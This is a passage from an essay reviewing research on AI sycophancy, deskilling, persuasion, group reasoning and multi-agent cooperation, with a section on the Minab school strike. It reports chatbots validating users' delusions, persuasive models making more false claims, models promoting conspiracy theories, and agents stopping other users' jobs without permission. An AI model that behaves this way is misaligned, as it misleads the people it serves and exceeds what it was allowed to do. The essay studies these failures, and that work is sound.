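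Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That limit is too pessimistic for most people, because the user in the model learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real user can ask a doctor, whose answer won't depend on what she told the chatbot. The model more closely fits someone like Torres after he had cut ties with his family. It is also weak evidence of how many people are at risk, since the researchers chose its numbers for plausibility and didn't estimate them from real conversations. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the suicides and refusals of cancer treatment that some reports connect with them.

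### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. The models rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality.

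Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

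Conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. This fits the simulations, where banning false statements left much of the problem in place. In one group of severe cases, users described glitches and coincidences as signs of persecution. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built larger theories on each confirmation.

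Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to the doctor also has potential for distortion, because the doctor shapes what the patient believes about his own health. Evidence of actual distortion was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In another 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values, typically sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures probably miss many cases, since the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

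The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. Claude could rate a case "severe" that a human rated "moderate", and its rating would still count as within one level.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, and many of those users had said they regretted it. People seem to dislike being led astray once they notice, but those who adopt a false belief usually don't notice.

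The share of flagged conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or only in which users left ratings.

### Can developers train it away?

Developers have made progress since then, and the clearest figures come from Anthropic. Its study of conversations from March and April 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of those where people wanted personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to make training data for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was also markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which err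 in the opposite direction.

This supports the view that sycophancy is a training fault that developers can fix, and so does a mathematical result from Shapira and colleagues. They derived the smallest correction that stops training from adding to sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with raters who prefer agreement two times out of three, the penalty is ln 2, which exactly cancels their preference. The researchers did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies what he believes.

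The opposing view is that sycophancy will persist because people like it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove something that brings users back, and that market forces alone probably won't fix it. Their evidence is what people said after a single conversation, which may not reliably predict what they will want after a year of bad advice. OpenAI also withdrew its update, which shows that a company can decide against a model its users seemed to like.

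Sharma and colleagues tested whether users' preference for answers that take over their judgement carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into giving such answers, had it answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's own reward models to pick the best answers. Selecting more strictly by the reward model's scores barely changed the share of bad answers, so this reward model did little to encourage or discourage them.

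Both views are partly right, and which one applies probably depends on how soon users discover their mistakes. A programmer whose AI agent praises faulty code will see the program fail, and he then has good reason to switch to a more honest product. A man whose chatbot assures him that his ex-wife was the problem may never find out if that is wrong. Demand for flattery is likely to last longest in conversations like his, and Anthropic's figures for relationships and spirituality fit that pattern. A developer can train against flattery there too, but it would lose some of its users' approval, and a competitor could offer them a more agreeable chatbot.

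Progress will also be hard to measure. Anthropic's test checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, avoids excessive praise and speaks frankly. A chatbot could score fairly well on all four and still mention mostly the facts that suit the user. In the simulations, users who had been warned found this kind of flattery the hardest to detect.

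## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to oversee it?

Noticing an AI's mistakes takes skill and attention even when the AI isn't flattering anyone. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) on her screen. The doctor may let the software do some of the looking. She may also lose skill, so that with the software off she finds fewer polyps than she used to, which researchers call deskilling. Or she may move on from a stretch of bowel because the software marked nothing there. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs.

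These effects often occur together, but they weaken human control in different ways. A doctor who has only handed over a task can take it back, but until she does, she sees the result and not the steps that led to it. A deskilled doctor can't take over if the software fails, and she will struggle to tell that it has failed. Automation bias can affect a doctor who still has her skills, if she is rushed or trusts the software too much. More training would do little for her, while a deskilled doctor would gain little from more time because she no longer knows what to look for. A rule that a human must approve every decision therefore depends on that person having both the skill and the time to check it.

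### Did doctors get worse without the software?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced polyp-detecting software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study was not a randomised trial, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of it, for example if doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have polyps.

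A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
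| Norwegian, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last phases was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to be informative about the experienced doctors, whose results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 24% in the odds of finding an adenoma. In Poland, those odds fell by about 31%. The Norwegian trial was less informative about the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

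Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on, a habit that could carry over to the next patient. The software also may not have weakened the experienced Norwegians' skills much in the first place, because it didn't help them find more polyps and they may have paid it little attention.

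If the effect is temporary, doctors could protect their skill by occasionally working without the software, but in most workplaces nobody takes a useful tool away.

### Learning a job with AI at hand

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar package of code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to finish as fast as they could. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

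Anthropic, where both researchers worked on the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz to test the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. They left out writing code because an AI can fix small mistakes in it. They think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to solve them alone.

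How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of these, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Those who had the AI do everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. But the six groups had only 26 people between them. People also chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The experiment tested knowledge straight after a single session, so it doesn't show how a year of such work would affect a programmer.

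Larger studies also link AI use to weaker skills, though with weaker evidence that AI is the cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. Those contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively instead of practising less. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had access to it, and they asked more often when help was cheaper.

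It is too early to say that AI is deskilling whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concedes that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because records of AI use show how people apply existing skills but little about whether they are forming new ones.

### Do people catch the errors?

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), directly tested how people check AI output. It showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

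Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though every screen displayed the rules. Just 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong.

Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, so someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

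Some obvious remedies did little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. Seeing three wrong answers at the start didn't make people more careful later. When participants had to type in the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they flagged fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy barely changed. Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

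The experiment shows that a human check can be thorough for one kind of error and nearly useless for another. It doesn't show that the AI made anyone less accurate, because no group read the tables without an AI. Real AI systems may be harder to check than this one, because they are usually right. Beck and colleagues cite research finding that people over-rely on an algorithm more when it has already outperformed them.

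### When is losing a skill harmless?

Hardly anyone can now navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has left people better off. Sharma and colleagues use this example to argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. That seems right. Satellite navigation is dependable, and drivers usually notice when it fails because the road doesn't match the map.

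A doctor gets no such warning of a missed polyp. The bowel looks healthy on the screen, and she can catch the mistake only by spotting the polyp herself, which is the skill she may be losing. A programmer has much the same problem when a program runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer.

Whether the loss matters in practice depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often its user notices. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and c is the share of errors a person catches, the share that gets through is

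e × (1 − c).

Suppose an AI gets 10% of figures wrong, all through digit slips, and reviewers catch 82% of the errors, as in the emissions experiment. Then 1.8% of the figures are still wrong after review. A better AI gets only 5% wrong, but all its errors are conceptual and reviewers catch 31% of them. That leaves 3.45% of the figures wrong, nearly twice as many, although the AI makes half as many mistakes. If the AI improves further and gets only 1% wrong, about 0.7% are still wrong after review, and the reviewers' weakness hardly matters unless a single error would be disastrous.

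### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US military intelligence still listed it that way.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of failures. Satellite images had shown changes to the site, including a football pitch and play markings, for almost a decade. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database's outdated entry then went into Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps plan strikes. Work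 on target lists that used to take hours took minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials also blamed people and the old data they had supplied. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI chose the target by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says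 humans kept the final decision.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission concluded that US forces had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Its report isn't legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

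If the officials' account is accurate, Minab is a case of automation bias but not of deskilling, because at least one analyst had the skill to see that the site had changed. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams, which might have checked the site, by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school.

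The Minab case also doesn't prove that AI made the error more likely. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people without any AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody checks, and that AI can speed up such errors. That is a plausible reading of Minab, because the false assumption was years old and the faster planning left less time to question it.

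### Who could check a far abler system?

On this evidence, the people in control of a superintelligence could probably say what they wanted and notice obvious failures, but they would be poor at catching a plausible answer that rests on a wrong assumption. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most conceptual errors, even though the task was simple enough to explain in three screens. A superintelligence would presumably make few careless mistakes, and its remaining errors would be the kind people find hardest to catch.

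Deskilling might matter less once AI does work that nobody could do however much they practised. It matters more before then, while programmers and doctors can still judge what AI produces. Shen and Tamkin warn that supervising increasingly capable systems will be harder if people understand less of the code.

The controllers could ask another AI to do the checking. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. A much more capable system might well have noticed the play markings at the school. But a second AI can make the same mistakes as the first. In Spiro's forecasting study, models from three different companies made very similar errors. Someone also still has to decide which system to trust when they disagree.

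Better fact-checking would also leave the people in charge to choose the goals. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused such strikes with victory. By July, according to reports O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets, and Iran was still fighting in late November.

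## Does AI make groups and publics reason and cooperate worse?

A group can often correct an individual's mistake. A colleague may spot the polyp that a deskilled doctor missed, and voters can remove leaders who confuse a long list of targets with a strategy. But this depends on whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one, avoid all making the same mistake, and act together once they know what to do. AI could affect all three, and researchers have studied persuasion the most.

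### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. The researchers had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 language models, and rate it again. Each model had been told which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 40 to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

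The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts, or claims that looked like facts. The researchers compared eight strategies. Models told to provide evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Appealing to the user's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, though many people worry about messages tailored to the individual.

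The more persuasive models and methods also tended to be less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o concentrated on evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by about 16 points, compared with 9 for the average chatbot they tested. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6. Of these, 30% would be inaccurate instead of 16%, which amounts to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

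The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer who trains a chatbot to win arguments may make it less truthful without intending to.

Human persuaders can't match this volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It lost its advantage over the best-coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Listeners' judgments about whether a speaker had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were false. Among people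 the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### The same method can correct a false belief

A chatbot can also use facts to talk people out of a mistaken belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Nieman Lab reports that belief fell by 20% on average among the 2,190 participants, and the effect had not diminished two months later. Conspiracy theories are hard to dislodge, so this is good evidence that AI can improve people's reasoning.

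AI may be about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, perhaps because its claims were new to them.

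Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its promotion of the theory, which now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Arguing against the theory worked about as well as before. The remaining effect of promotion came partly from true facts that the model had chosen selectively, much like the truthful flattery in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. Among newer models allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead of promoting it, so belief fell by 14 points.

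Two other results are more encouraging. When a model later corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Also, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points after a model argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points, or not at all, after a model argued for it.

Whether a chatbot informs or misleads therefore depends largely on its operator's instructions and the limits its developer set. GPT-5.2 protected its users by refusing its operator's instructions, so better control of AI would not by itself have protected them.

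### Who would sit through the conversation?

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China, doubts that the effects will persist outside the laboratory. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she told the China scholar Rory Truex that in a real election many candidates and parties would use these tools to compete for voters' limited attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durably changing opinion on a large scale will remain difficult.

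Opinions of well-known candidates also seem harder to move than opinions on issues. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That effect is much smaller than the effects on issues, but about four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

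A chatbot may be able to affect politics without changing people's minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an AI asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect was on people who already supported the cause. Filling the conversation with facts was the best way to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. However, the participants were in a paid survey, and signing a petition takes little effort.

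Pan's objection is strong against a campaign that has to lure voters into talking to its chatbot, but weaker against a company whose chatbot people already consult every day. Pan worries about such companies too. In a joint interview, she and her colleague Molly Roberts said information may be becoming centralised again, as it was when a few television channels dominated. If people come to rely on a few models to write and to learn about the world, Pan said, whoever controls those models will have a lot of influence. Rival parties could then have equal access to persuasive AI and still depend on a developer that decides which positions its model will argue for.

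### Better answers, fewer ideas

A few popular models can make people think alike even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. One person suggested aliens sucking out the stars' energy, another a cloud moving across the galaxy, and another an artist erasing an illusion. A language model's answers included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter organisms, and a living wave of dark matter. Raters generally scored the AI's work higher for quality, but its answers were all more or less the same.

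Nguyen and colleagues measure a group's diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of the group uses AI, the diversity is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two answers written without AI, A is the difference between two written with it, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose H and M are both 0.6 and A is 0.3. When half the group uses AI, diversity falls only from 0.6 to 0.525, because three quarters of the pairs still include someone who worked alone. When the other half starts using it, diversity falls to 0.3. The loss is easy to miss until most people have adopted the same tool.

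A group can then do worse although each member does better. Imagine ten people looking for the cause of a fault, each with a 20% chance of thinking of it. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose they all ask an AI that is right 40% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. Each person's chance has doubled, but the group's has fallen to 40%. (Real people share blind spots too, so the true gap would be smaller, and the group must also recognise the right answer when it hears it.)

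Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared metaphors written by native and non-native speakers of English. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some came up with their own metaphor and had the AI help explain it. Software scored how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic. Among native speakers, similarity rose from 0.421 without AI to 0.457 with AI ideas. Among non-native speakers, it rose from 0.398 to 0.451. Non-native speakers wrote noticeably more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups when both received AI ideas.

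When the AI only helped with the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as they had been without AI (0.426 and 0.409), although the explanations became more alike in style. This suggests that writers could easily keep the group's ideas varied by coming up with their own before asking the AI for help. But they have little reason to do so, because independent raters gave higher creativity scores to people who had received the AI's ideas, even though this practice made the group's ideas less varied.

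AI can't easily restore the variety, either. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate the participants, using details such as their age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had taken their ideas from AI. Nguyen and colleagues preserved more diversity by using a mixture of models and letting people work with the AI in smaller steps. But a mixture helps only to the extent that the models differ, and the models in Spiro's forecasting study made much the same errors.

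Some evidence of convergence comes from outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better but converged on similar opening moves. This convergence may do little harm in chess, where a computer can judge an opening very well, but it is more worrying in politics or science, where people may not discover for years that the popular answer was wrong.

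### One agent each, or one for everyone

People with plenty of ideas and sound judgement can still fail to cooperate. When they share a limited resource, such as a fishery or a budget, each person gets the full benefit of taking more, while the whole group shares the loss. If nobody holds back, the resource runs out and everyone is worse off. People have dealt with this problem for centuries through rules, trust and negotiation, but they are now starting to leave the negotiation to AI agents.

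*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when they do. In one of its 77 scenarios, four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, but their jobs would use 288 million. Someone has to decide which jobs matter most, or the budget will go to jobs that never finish. The paper compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.

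| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | beat the single agent in groups of four and eight |
| Queue for adding code to a project (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patients seen in time, displaced patients rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

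In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

Greed seems to explain only part of this. In the budget scenarios, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but teams usually scored higher when this happened. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often ordered before the message arrived.

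When agents reason alike, cooperation can suffer as well as creativity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete and tended to crowd onto the same resource. With one model, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.1.

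*Worse Together* compares two ways of using AI. No humans shared the budget or ran the clinic, so it doesn't show that AI makes people cooperate worse than they would without it. Four human researchers arguing over a budget might have done worse than any of the agents. Of the two approaches, the centralised one worked better. A single agent that knows what everyone wants can set priorities without negotiating. A government could make the same argument for running a whole economy through one system, and whoever gave that system its instructions would decide whose needs came first.

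The remedies weaken that argument considerably. In the clinic, agents serving separate patients overtook the single agent once they all had the same instructions, such as not sending an urgent patient away without an appointment. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they all knew the order of priority. For the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. In these reruns, 73% succeeded when agents had to read their messages before placing an order, compared with 46% when the teams just tried again. Shared rules provided much of the benefit of a central agent, as they do among people. But somebody has to write the rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that run into each other in a shared workspace may have no leader or added guidance.

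### Could AI make citizens harder to fool?

The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI could shift power from politicians to voters. Checking whether a minister's claim fits the evidence, or contradicts what she said two years ago, takes time and expertise that most people don't have. He thinks an AI agent could do it almost immediately for anyone, and that politicians who expected this would have more reason to avoid dubious claims. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them more accurate and better at telling true information from false.

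Their gains were about the same as those from an ordinary internet search. This result is more modest than Page's scenario, but it counts against the fear that people who ask chatbots about politics will end up misinformed. AI may also reach people who would never have searched.

Software can watch what politicians do as well as what they say. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a program called Rosie, which examines parliamentarians' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. *Building Political Superintelligence* imagines AI delegates that would follow council and school-board meetings for each citizen and flag decisions that affect them. The essay cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder. This is good evidence that informed voters change how politicians behave,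 though it concerns newspapers, not AI.

AI might also help people who disagree find common ground. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of a language model nicknamed the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive subjects such as immigration, and the model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. These tests and the conspiracy dialogues are the strongest experimental support for the hopeful case, because participants changed their views rather than just learning facts. In both experiments, however, researchers with no stake in the outcome wrote the AI's instructions.

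Political use of AI could also cause harm that nobody intended. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but little from established newspapers. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) worries that when citizens call a referendum themselves, AI could draft the proposal and gather the signatures in days instead of years, leaving little time for debate. His scenario is fictional and set in 2029, but real campaigns that want to win also have no reason to wait for a debate.

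Page's good scenario requires AI that serves each citizen, with companies having little central influence over what it tells people. Current AI delegates don't meet that condition, because they run on models that companies own and can alter at any time. *Building Political Superintelligence* discusses the example of a citizen who tells his agent to file a complaint against the company that built its model. He would have no reliable way to check whether the agent was putting his interests before the company's.

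## Why have rulers always needed other people, and what changes if AI replaces them?

Rulers have always had trouble telling whether their human agents serve them, just as a citizen may be unable to tell whether his AI agent serves him or its maker. No ruler can police a city, collect taxes or fight a war alone. He needs other people to do these things, and they have interests of their own, which gives them power over him in three ways.

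Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is dangerous for a government to mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

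Workers pay for the state. In the United States about 60% of national income goes to people for their labour, and most governments get much of their revenue by taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that rulers built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Workers can also organise. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites a comparison of Tunisia and Egypt after the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in 2010. Tunisia had a powerful, independent labour union that pressed the new regime to become democratic, while Egypt's rulers had already repressed or bought off such groups.

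Capable subordinates can rebel. Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation that from 1945 to the late 1980s, autocrats lost power most often through coups by rivals inside the regime.

In the past, new technology has changed which people rulers need. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them. Japan's rulers then depended on a larger group of people, but AI could let rulers depend on a much smaller one.

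### What loyalty costs

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a general theory of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people whose support a ruler must keep the winning coalition, and the larger pool from which the ruler draws them the selectorate. In a democracy the coalition may be half the voters, too many to bribe one by one, so a leader does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads. An autocrat may need only a few hundred officers and officials, and can pay them privately.

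Suppose a ruler collects $100 million a year and needs 100 supporters from a pool of 1,000. A rival could promise his whole first year's revenue to the same 100 people, which is $1 million each. But once in power the rival will choose a new coalition from the pool, so anyone who defects to him has only a one in ten chance of being paid after that. To keep a supporter, the ruler must pay at least

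g = (1 − d)(R/W) / (1 − dW/S)

a year, where R is the revenue, W the size of the coalition, S the size of the pool, and d what a dollar next year is worth to the supporter today. If d is 0.8, that comes to about $217,000 each, or $21.7 million in all, and the ruler keeps the rest. If he needed 500 of the 1,000, a defector would have an even chance of staying in favour, and the coalition would cost $33.3 million. Supporters are cheap when they are easy to replace.

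This simplified version of the theory leaves out public spending and treats all supporters as equally useful. Real subordinates differ in ability, and the able ones are dangerous to a ruler. A general who can win a war, for example, can also lead a coup. Because of this loyalty-competence trade-off, autocrats have often preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, whom Hannah Arendt called "crackpots and fools" in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), and have governed badly as a result.

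Suppose staying in office is worth $500 million to a ruler. An able general would bring in $20 million a year more than a fool would, but would raise the yearly chance of a coup from 1% to 6%. Those five percentage points cost the ruler an average of $25 million a year, so he appoints the fool. If he could watch the able general closely enough to bring the risk down to 3%, the cost would drop to $10 million and he would appoint the able general instead.

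### Watching officials, or doing without them

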